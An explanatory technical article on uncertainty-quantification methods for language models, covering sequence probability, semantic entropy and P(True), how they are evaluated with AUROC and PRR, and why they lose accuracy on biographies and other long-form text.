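# Why uncertainty methods built for short answers lose accuracy on biographies, reports and summaries

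## How uncertainty is measured for short answers

A language model such as GPT-4 produces fluent text whether or not the text is true. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to predict, from the model's own behaviour, which of its outputs are wrong. Each method gives an output an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. A system can then withhold its highest-scoring answers, pass them to a person, or look up the facts. Unlike fact-checking tools, these methods don't need an outside source of facts to score an answer. This is an advantage because such sources are generally incomplete, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025).

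Researchers built most of these methods for questions with very short answers. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical response in earlier work at under ten words. Reference answers average about four tokens in two question sets often used in this field, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The methods lose accuracy on biographies, reports and summaries, but their definitions are easiest to follow on short questions.

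### Tokens and their probabilities

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common words are usually single tokens. The model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers, called sampled responses, on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The system almost always picks the most probable token when the temperature is near zero, and it draws from the model's computed probabilities unchanged when the temperature is one.

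A model's token probabilities can reveal errors because of how it is trained. Training raises the probability of whichever token actually came next in a large body of text. When that text consistently supports one answer, most of the probability goes to one continuation. When the model has learned only the type of answer, such as a painter or a year, several continuations are about equally likely, and which one it produces is partly chance. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the resulting errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

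*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), gives direct evidence that the probabilities carry this kind of information. The researchers tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. This held only when the question showed lettered options. Without them, the probability of a right answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Further training on human feedback also made calibration much worse, although a single temperature adjustment largely repaired it.

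If the training text repeats a misconception, the model may produce it with high probability on every run. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such consistent errors, and neither can any other score that relies on spread or disagreement.

### Scores from a single answer

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The simplest score uses the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

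$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before the $l$-th. The uncertainty score is $1 - P(y \mid x)$ or $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which ranks answers in the same order. This score is crude but hard to beat on short outputs. Vashurin and colleagues found it the best of all the methods they tested for the model Stable LM 2 12B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also complain that many papers omit it from their comparisons and use entropy-based scores that often do worse.

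A product of numbers below one shrinks as it gets longer. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81; twenty such tokens give 0.12, though no single step was any less certain. Length normalization removes the effect by averaging the log-probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Raising $e$ to this power gives the perplexity. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, normalized in this way to compare translations and speech transcripts of different lengths. The drawback, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty*, is that normalizing assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. This assumption is sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalization made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are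 a word or a short phrase.

Both scores use only the probability of the token that came out. Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token had a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms, as throughout) if one other token has the remaining probability, and 2.65 if fifty others have 0.01 each, but the sequence probability is the same in both cases.

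### Scores from several sampled responses

Instead of examining one answer, a method can examine the range of answers that the model might have given. Predictive entropy does this for whole answers:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

Predictive entropy is low when one answer holds most of the probability and high when many answers each hold a little. It cannot be computed exactly because it is a sum over every possible string of tokens. In practice, researchers estimate it by sampling $K$ responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log P(y^{(k)} \mid x)$, with or without length normalization. Malinin and Gales used ensembles of several separately trained models. Kuhn and colleagues drew the samples from one model, which makes the approach practical for large models.

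Predictive entropy treats differently worded answers as different, even when they mean the same thing. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore gets a high uncertainty score, although both give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to fix this.

The first is to sample a number of answers, usually about ten. The second is to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either would make the other true. A trained classifier or a second language model decides this, and it gets the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 such decisions by hand, the classifier was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. The third step adds up the probability within each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

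$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

Many commercial systems have not provided token probabilities. For these systems, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version, in which $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of sampled responses that fall in group $c$. It performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities, and it is easy to calculate by hand.

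Five runs on the question "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" might give "Rembrandt", "Rembrandt painted it", "The painter was Rembrandt van Rijn", "Frans Hals" and "Johannes Vermeer". Given the question, the first three answers entail one another. The other two differ in meaning from those three and from each other.

| Group | Responses | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 3 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
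| Frans Hals | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Johannes Vermeer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 5 | 1.0 | 0.950 |

The semantic entropy is 0.95. If the calculation had treated the five strings as five different answers, the result would have been $\ln 5 = 1.61$, the highest value possible with five samples. If all five answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would have been zero, the lowest possible value, even if every run had produced the wrong answer "Frans Hals".

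The 0.95 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the system shows the user "Rembrandt" or "Johannes Vermeer". Sequence probability instead scores the particular answer.

Two answers either share a group or don't, with no allowance for partial overlap, and this can cause errors even on short answers. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, one model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

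Graded similarity avoids the hard boundary. A function $s(y_i, y_j)$ gives each pair of sampled responses a number between 0 and 1. It may be the overlap in words, or the probability of entailment that the classifier reports. Lexical similarity averages word overlap over all pairs, and a low average signals uncertainty. The degree-matrix score, one of several that Vashurin and colleagues describe, subtracts the average over the whole table of pairs from one:

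$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(y_i, y_j)$$

In the Rembrandt example, let $s$ be 1 for responses in the same group and 0 for responses in different groups. The table has 25 cells, counting each response paired with itself, and 11 of them contain a 1, so the score is $1 - 11/25 = 0.56$. Word overlap would give a higher score, because "Rembrandt" and "Rembrandt painted it" share only one distinct word out of three.

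The sampling temperature also affects how well these methods work. Samples drawn at a low temperature are nearly identical, so they reveal little about the model's uncertainty, and raising the temperature too far makes the answers themselves worse. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another method prompts the model to judge a proposed answer. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model is given the question and the proposed answer, then asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability it assigns to "(A)" is called P(True), and the uncertainty score is $1 - P(\text{True})$. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often near 50%. Listing five of the model's own sampled responses first, as "brainstormed ideas", improved performance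 on all the short-answer tasks, but the gain was smaller on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code.

P(True) seems to need a capable model. Vashurin and colleagues found that it was no better than chance in most cases with Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and suggested that the models were too small. In verbalized confidence, a simpler related method, the model writes a number for how likely its answer is to be correct.

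### Measuring whether a score works

These scores are useful mainly for comparing answers, and a good method gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

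Farquhar and colleagues used this measure to compare methods across five question sets and six open models from 2023, with answers of about a sentence. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over strings, which doesn't group answers by meaning. An earlier experiment by Kuhn and colleagues shows why semantic entropy helps detect wrong answers. They sampled ten responses to each TriviaQA question from the 30-billion-parameter model OPT. The responses had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

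Computing AUROC requires labeling every answer right or wrong, which is now usually done by a program. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. About 60% used AUROC and 91% used an automated judge of correctness, but fewer than a quarter of those with an automated judge had checked it against people. This check matters because, in their own tests, a poor judge often moved the best of seven methods down to between fourth and sixth place. Small differences between methods in this literature therefore deserve some suspicion.

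The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, does not need a yes-or-no label. It works with any measure of quality, including partial marks. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the calculation. Sort the outputs by uncertainty. Drop the most uncertain share $\alpha$ and average the quality of the rest. Repeat for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, plot the averages, and take the area $A$ under the curve. Then compare that area with what a random order and a perfect order (the "oracle") would give:

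$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. A negative ratio means the order is worse than random, because the uncertainty score tends to be higher for better outputs. Malinin and Gales value the ratio because it does not depend on how often a model errs, so strong and weak models can be compared on the same scale.

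*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five newer models, including GPT-4.1. On 539 questions with exactly one right answer, average PRR ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. Plain sequence probability scored 0.580 and semantic entropy 0.589, a much smaller gap than the 2024 AUROC results would suggest. This may be partly because the 2024 study asked for full sentences, which can be worded in more ways, and compared semantic entropy with string entropy rather than with plain sequence probability. The 2026 study also rewrote its questions so that any of several answers would be correct, for instance by asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Sampled responses to such questions can disagree and all be right, and every method's PRR fell by between 0.13 and 0.35.

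Neither AUROC nor PRR requires a cut-off, but anyone who uses an uncertainty score has to pick one. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the gap between that target and the share actually caught. With Llama-3-8B answering TriviaQA questions, the average gap for P(True) was 0.035 when the cut-off was also set on TriviaQA and 0.255 when it was set on school mathematics problems. The gap for semantic entropy rose less, from 0.035 to 0.073.

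### Claims and factual precision

A biography has no single right-or-wrong label, so grading one takes an extra step. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into what they call atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The plainer word is claims. "Rembrandt finished *The Night Watch* in 1642 for a militia company in Amsterdam" contains at least three: who painted it, when he finished it, and for whom. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that a chosen reference source supports. With $A_y$ for the list of claims in text $y$, and $C$ for the source:

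$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. If Wikipedia supports 24 of a text's 30 claims, the text has a factual precision of 0.8.

Min and colleagues prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into claims, human annotators corrected the split, and a second group checked each claim against English Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. When two annotators labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. Later work mostly automates both extraction and checking, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) does with open models.

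The measure relies on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, the source does not contradict itself, and all claims matter equally. A wrong birthplace therefore counts no more than a wrong middle name. The measure also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography of two safe sentences can score 1.0.

Once each text has a factual precision, researchers can test a response-level score (one uncertainty score for the whole output) by correlating it with that precision. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient does the same for their ranks. Uncertainty should be high where precision is low, so a good score has a coefficient near −1. Zhang and colleagues evaluate long text this way. Vashurin and colleagues note that correlation gives little idea of how much output quality improves when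 a user discards the uncertain outputs. PRR measures this improvement. Researchers can instead test a claim-level score, which is an uncertainty score for one claim within the text. Each claim is either supported or not, so AUROC applies again.

### Five assumptions behind the short-answer methods

The methods and their usual tests rely on five conditions that a question like the one about *The Night Watch* automatically meets.

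1. The answer is right or wrong as a whole. "Rembrandt" is right and "Frans Hals" is wrong, so a single score can stand for everything in the answer.
2. Its few tokens mostly carry the fact. In an answer of four tokens, a low probability usually falls on the name or date that the question asked for.
3. Two answers either mean the same or do not. A classifier can therefore sort sampled responses into groups, and the spread over groups reflects doubt about the fact.
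4. No long text of the model's own precedes the fact. The probability of "Rembrandt" depends on the question and on at most a few words of the reply.
5. The test questions resemble those met in use. An AUROC measured on trivia, or a cut-off chosen on it, then holds for the questions that users go on to ask.

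## How much accuracy is lost on long text

A short answer is either right or wrong, so there is only one thing to predict. For a biography, a method can predict either how accurate the whole text is or which of its claims are false. A user with many generated biographies may want to have the least accurate ones checked first, and one response-level score per biography is enough to rank them by factual precision. A user who wants to find the false claims in a single biography needs claim-level scores, since a response-level score doesn't show where the errors are.

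An AUROC computed over claims from many texts partly measures how well a method ranks the texts, so a method can score above chance even if it is useless for finding the false claims within each text. Suppose one biography has two false claims out of ten and another has six out of ten, and a method gives every claim in the first an uncertainty score of 0.3 and every claim in the second a score of 0.7. These scores rank the biographies correctly but don't separate true claims from false ones within either. The AUROC over all twenty claims is still 0.71, because six of the eight false claims are in the biography with the higher scores.

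The methods built for short answers give one score per response, so most tests of them on long text are tests of ranking.

### Six models and 500 biographies

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the first broad test of these methods on long text. They prompted six models for biographies of 500 people, estimated each biography's factual precision with an automatic version of FActScore, and correlated it with ten uncertainty scores. All six models date from 2023 or earlier. Sequence probability and semantic entropy need token probabilities, so the researchers ran them only on the three open models: Yi-34B-Chat, Tulu-2-70B and Vicuna-33B. The table gives Pearson coefficients for five of the ten scores, where −1 would be best. Luq, the researchers' own method, splits a response into sentences and checks each against the other sampled responses.

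| Model | Average factual precision | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Number of meaning groups | Lexical similarity | Luq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | – | – | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | – | – | −0.12 | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.56 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.70 | −0.74 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 0.47 | −0.17 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.78 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.43 | – | – | −0.53 | −0.67 | −0.85 |
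| Vicuna-33B | 0.43 | −0.29 | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.72 |

The square of a Pearson coefficient is the share of variation that a linear fit explains. Sequence probability explains only 3% to 8% of the variation in factual precision this way, and semantic entropy explains 26% to 34%.

The number of meaning groups did surprisingly badly, given how well it had worked for Kuhn and colleagues on trivia questions. For GPT-4's biographies, its Pearson coefficient was close to zero, and its Spearman coefficient was slightly positive (0.04) when it should have been negative.

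Lexical similarity, a simple measure of word overlap, performed much better. It beat semantic entropy on two of the three open models, and only Luq beat it on GPT-3.5. These results show that some short-answer methods fail on long text, but not that all of them do.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the test with descriptions of diseases, using GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat. For Yi, the coefficients were −0.20 for sequence probability, −0.53 for semantic entropy, −0.64 for lexical similarity and −0.71 for Luq, all close to the figures for biographies.

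Most of GPT-4's biographies were accurate and had low uncertainty, which left little variation for a correlation to measure, so the GPT-4 row doesn't prove that uncertainty scores work worse on better models. GPT-4 also declined 13% of the requests, and the correlations exclude those. If it mostly declined requests about the people it had the least information about, the refusals removed the cases that a score could most easily have flagged.

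A bigger limitation here is that the experiment didn't also test the scores on short questions put to the same models. It shows that several scores track the accuracy of biographies poorly and that Luq tracks it better, but not how much accuracy the scores lost on long text.

### Newer models and a second set of subjects

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. They used 500 biography prompts and added 400 prompts asking for facts about 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 human nerves and 100 mountains. For each prompt, they scored one response by comparing it with ten others. A model split each response into claims and graded them against the subject's Wikipedia article.

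The researchers applied five short-answer scores to whole responses and compared them with scores computed by rating each claim or sentence separately and averaging the ratings across the text. All the scores measure confidence, the opposite of uncertainty, so a good one has a correlation near +1 with factual precision.

BERTScore, one of the short-answer scores, matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using numerical representations from a trained language model, and averages the similarities. Non-contradiction, another short-answer score, is one minus a trained classifier's estimated probability that two responses contradict each other. Each cell of the table gives the Pearson coefficient for biographies, then the one for science and geography.

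| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, whole response | 0.47 / 0.03 | 0.35 / −0.02 | 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.31 / −0.05 | 0.31 / −0.02 |
| BERTScore, whole response | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.04 | 0.58 / −0.22 |
| Non-contradiction, whole response | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.29 |
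| Entailment, claim by claim | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.09 |
| Non-contradiction, claim by claim | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.38 |

On biographies, checking each claim for entailment clearly beat semantic entropy for every model. BERTScore came close to claim-by-claim entailment on the two GPT models, where it was 0.01 behind, but it was 0.12 to 0.15 behind on the Gemini and Llama models. The results for length-normalized sequence probability depended heavily on which company made the model, with a correlation of 0.03 for both Gemini models, 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o. By rank correlation, it was the best score tested on GPT-4o's biographies, at 0.49.

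Nearly every method did worse on science and geography than on biographies. Averaged over the five models, the result for semantic entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.05, and the result for BERTScore fell from 0.59 to 0.02. Anyone who chose BERTScore because of its results on biographies would have found it useless for geography texts.

Claim-by-claim entailment fell sharply too. On science and geography, non-contradiction between whole responses beat it for all five models, which is evidence against the view that scoring claims separately is what matters. Replacing entailment with non-contradiction helped there whether or not the method split the text into claims, and splitting helped further for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which whole-response non-contradiction had the highest correlation of any score, at 0.62, though the best claim-based score reached 0.61. By rank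 correlation, the claim-based score did better, at 0.51 compared with 0.45 for the whole-response score.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that different scores did best on the second set partly because the extra noise in scores for single claims compounds when the scores are averaged. This may also help explain why the second set was so much harder, as may their choice of subjects. They took the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, which leaves out obscure ones and may leave less variation in accuracy for a score to detect.

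These texts were also fairly short. The biographies averaged 80 to 96 words, and the science and geography responses averaged 132 to 156. Results on texts of this length may not carry over to a report of several pages.

### Short and long answers from the same models

Measuring the loss requires testing the same uncertainty scores on short and long answers from the same models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It tests 46 scores on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023. The short questions had reference answers averaging about 6 tokens, and the long ones asked for texts of around 235 tokens. Each set had 2,000 test questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

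| Score | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Degree matrix, using entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Degree matrix, using contradiction | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Luq | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 |

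Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so what matters is a score's margin above that. On long text, sequence probability's margin falls from 0.21 to 0.06, a loss of about 70%. Semantic entropy loses nearly 80% of its margin, and Luq loses more than a third, even though it was designed for long text. Among the scores that worked on short answers, those based on contradiction lose the least, which fits what Bouchard and colleagues found on science and geography. P(True) shows no comparable loss because it was no better than guessing on either short answers or long text.

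The loss varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Mistral 7B, Luq fell from 0.80 to 0.61 and sequence probability from 0.76 to 0.52. On Llama 2 13B, Luq fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, and the contradiction-based degree matrix rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.68.

How fair is this comparison? The models and the scores are the same on both sides, which is a real improvement on earlier tests. The questions are different, though, and so is the meaning of an error. A short answer counts as an error if it is wrong. For a long answer, Agnimo and colleagues combined factual precision with a measure of quantity, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32 and capped at one. They took the harmonic mean of the two and counted anything below 0.5 as an error. If a text has $m$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, and $s$ is at most 32, this works out as

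$$F = \frac{2s}{m + 32}$$

A text with ten claims, all supported, has $F = 20/42 = 0.48$ and counts as an error, so an uncertainty score that correctly gives it a low value is penalized. The share of claims that must be supported to pass also depends on the number of claims. Llama 2 13B averaged about 19 claims per text, and a text of that size needs 13 supported claims, or 68%, to pass. Mistral averaged about 39, and a text of that size needs 18, or 46%. Some of the measured loss must arise because $F$ depends on the number of claims as well as their truth, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the published numbers.

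The models were also very weak by current standards, getting 7% to 13% of the short questions right. It is unknown whether stronger models lose as much, and the differences between these three are a reason not to assume they do.

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests long and short answers on the same facts, so differences in what is asked don't affect the comparison. It is built from Wikidata, a public database, and has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. A long question might ask for an introduction to the film *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, release date and awards. Matching short questions ask for each of these separately, and each has a known answer.

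Yang and colleagues studied uncertainty expressed in words, such as "I am not sure", rather than as numerical scores. They told ten models to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure. To find out what a model knew, they asked it short questions, five times each, and counted a fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong.

The models hardly ever hedged on facts outside their knowledge, in either short or long answers. The highest rate was 6%, for GPT-4 in long answers. Eight of the ten models hedged on a smaller share of these unknown facts in long answers than in short ones, which looks like the expected loss, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hedged on a larger share. For nine of the ten models, a larger share of the hedges fell on unknown facts in long answers than in short ones. Because the rates are so low, the comparison is only weak evidence of how format affects hedging.

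On the paired questions, all ten models stated a smaller share of their known facts correctly in long answers than in short ones. GPT-4 stated 87% correctly in long answers and 95% in short ones. So some errors in a long text are about facts that the same model can supply when asked directly, and an estimate of whether the model knows the fact will miss these errors.

The other result is that hedging learned from long answers carried over to short ones much better than hedging learned from short answers carried over to long ones. Before any extra training, Llama 3 8B hedged on 2% of unknown facts in short answers and 1% in long ones. Training only on short examples raised these figures to 39% and 13%, while training on long examples raised them to 71% and 41%. Training on long examples also reduced the share of known facts that the model stated correctly in long answers, from 82% to 58%.

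Yang and colleagues note that their questions would also suit tests of numerical uncertainty scores. Such a test would measure the loss more fairly than those above, although a question that lists the facts to cover is still easier to grade than an open request for a biography.

### Whether faulty labels explain the loss

A simpler explanation for the weak results on long text is that the uncertainty scores might be fine and the labels wrong. Checking a biography takes dozens of judgments, usually made by a program, and every wrong judgment counts against the uncertainty scores.

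The effect is easy to work out when the mistakes are random. AUROC compares an item labeled wrong with an item labeled right. Suppose half the items are truly wrong and the labeler errs on a share $e$ of them, regardless of the uncertainty score. If both labels in a pair are correct, the wrong item has the higher score with a probability equal to the true AUROC. If both labels are mistaken, the probability is one minus the true AUROC. If only one is mistaken, the two items are really of the same kind, and the comparison is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives

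$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(1 - 2e)$$

A true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.81 when 11% of the labels are wrong and as 0.66 when 30% are. These error rates are realistic for programs that check claims automatically, whose reported agreement with human labels is 70% for FActScore, 84% for SAFE and 89% for BAFE. Not every disagreement is an error by the program, since human annotators don't fully agree with one another either. Still, labels like these could make an excellent claim-level score look mediocre, so the best claim-level AUROCs that Bouchard and colleagues report, 0.67 to 0.80, may well understate how good the scores are.

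Unbalanced data makes this worse. Suppose 90 of 100 texts are wrong and a judge mislabels one in ten at random. The texts labeled right will then include 9 that are right and 9 that are wrong. This mislabeling removes half the distance between the true AUROC and 0.5, compared with a fifth on balanced data. The answers in the test by Agnimo and colleagues were similarly unbalanced, with between 74% and 93% counted as errors.

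Label errors matter much less for ranking whole texts by factual precision, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel when a text has dozens of claims. Zhang and colleagues checked FActScore against human judgments on a small sample and found a text-level Pearson correlation of 0.88. If the remaining errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score and the relationships are roughly linear, a measured correlation is about 0.88 times the true one. Correcting for this would change the correlations for sequence probability from between −0.17 and −0.29 to between −0.19 and −0.32, so it would still be a poor guide to a biography's accuracy.

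Random label errors also can't explain why some methods lose so much more than others. The factor $1 - 2e$ in the formula is the same for every method, and so is the smaller factor that applies to unbalanced data. In the comparison of short and long answers, the number of meaning groups kept 13% of its advantage over guessing, sequence probability 29%, Luq 63% and the contradiction-based degree matrix 79%. Random label errors alone would have left every score with the same share. Unless the degree matrix really works better on long text than on short, random errors in the long-text labels removed no more than about a fifth of any method's advantage, and the rest of the loss must have another cause.

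Agnimo and colleagues also replaced the Llama judge with Qwen2.5 72B, keeping the same texts and uncertainty scores. The order of the methods hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.995. This supports the ranking of the methods, but the labels themselves seem less reliable. On Mistral's long texts, the two judges agreed on only 72% of the labels. Because the labels are yes-or-no, one judge must be wrong wherever they disagree, so at least one judge mislabeled 14% or more of those texts. Luq and sequence probability also lost the most accuracy on Mistral, and bad labels probably explain some of that loss.

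Uncertainty scores also did badly when people labelled the errors. The same researchers tested their 46 scores on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other responses averaging 194 tokens, in which annotators had marked every passage that the source text didn't support. This is a different kind of error, because a statement can be true and still have no support in the source. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.42 and Luq 0.37, both worse than guessing. Sequence probability reached 0.64, which was still lower than the 0.69 from counting the tokens in a response.

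That last figure points to a more troublesome kind of label error, one that depends on the length of the answer. If an uncertainty score also depends on length, it can agree with the labels because of length rather than correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a shared bias of this kind distorts the ranking of methods, whereas random errors favor no method. They looked for this bias in experiments with eight uncertainty methods, four models, four sets of questions and seven ways of grading an answer.

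One of the seven was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The usual version balances the share of the reference that the answer covers against the share of the answer that matches. If the reference is "Rembrandt", the answer "Rembrandt" gets 1. The answer "The Night Watch was painted by Rembrandt" gets 0.25 because only one of its seven words matches, so it counts as wrong under the commonly used cut-off of 0.5. Sequence probability tends to rate the full sentence as more uncertain because it is longer, and is then scored as having detected an error even though the answer is correct.

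Santilli and colleagues found that counting tokens or characters looked like a competitive uncertainty method when they graded answers by word overlap or by similarity of numerical representations, but came last when a language model did the grading. Four human annotators labeled each of 450 answers, and their labels agreed best with language-model judges and with AlignScore, a model trained to tell whether one text supports another.

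Much of the early work on short answers judged correctness with ROUGE-L, which may flatter sequence probability and other methods that depend on length. If so, comparing an old short-answer AUROC with a recent result on biographies would make the loss look larger than it is. The comparison by Agnimo and colleagues doesn't have this particular problem, because they used a language model to judge both formats. Even there, the number of tokens predicted errors on short answers with an AUROC of 0.61 but was useless on the long texts, most of which ran up to the length limit. Length-sensitive scores may therefore lose some of their accuracy on long text just because length no longer helps predict errors.

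Santilli and colleagues tested only question answering, and they recommend checking any language-model judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. They also warn against using one model both to judge answers and to compute the uncertainty score, since its mistakes could then affect both. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract and grade the claims, and it was also one of the five models they tested. The grader was given the Wikipedia article, which should reduce the problem, but the strong results for that model's biographies are worth rechecking with a different judge.

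## One score for a text that is partly true and partly false

Short-answer methods assume that an answer is right or wrong as a whole. A biography makes dozens of claims, and a single yes-or-no label for all of them carries little information, because almost every biography gets the same label. Suppose each claim is true with probability $p$, independently of the others. A text of $n$ claims then has no errors with probability $p^n$:

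| Precision per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, only about 21% of texts with 30 claims are free of error. If a text is labeled correct only when every claim is supported, the other 79% count as wrong, whether the model got one date wrong or made up a whole career. Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies with factual precision of 66.7% and 10%, which would both score zero under this strict label.

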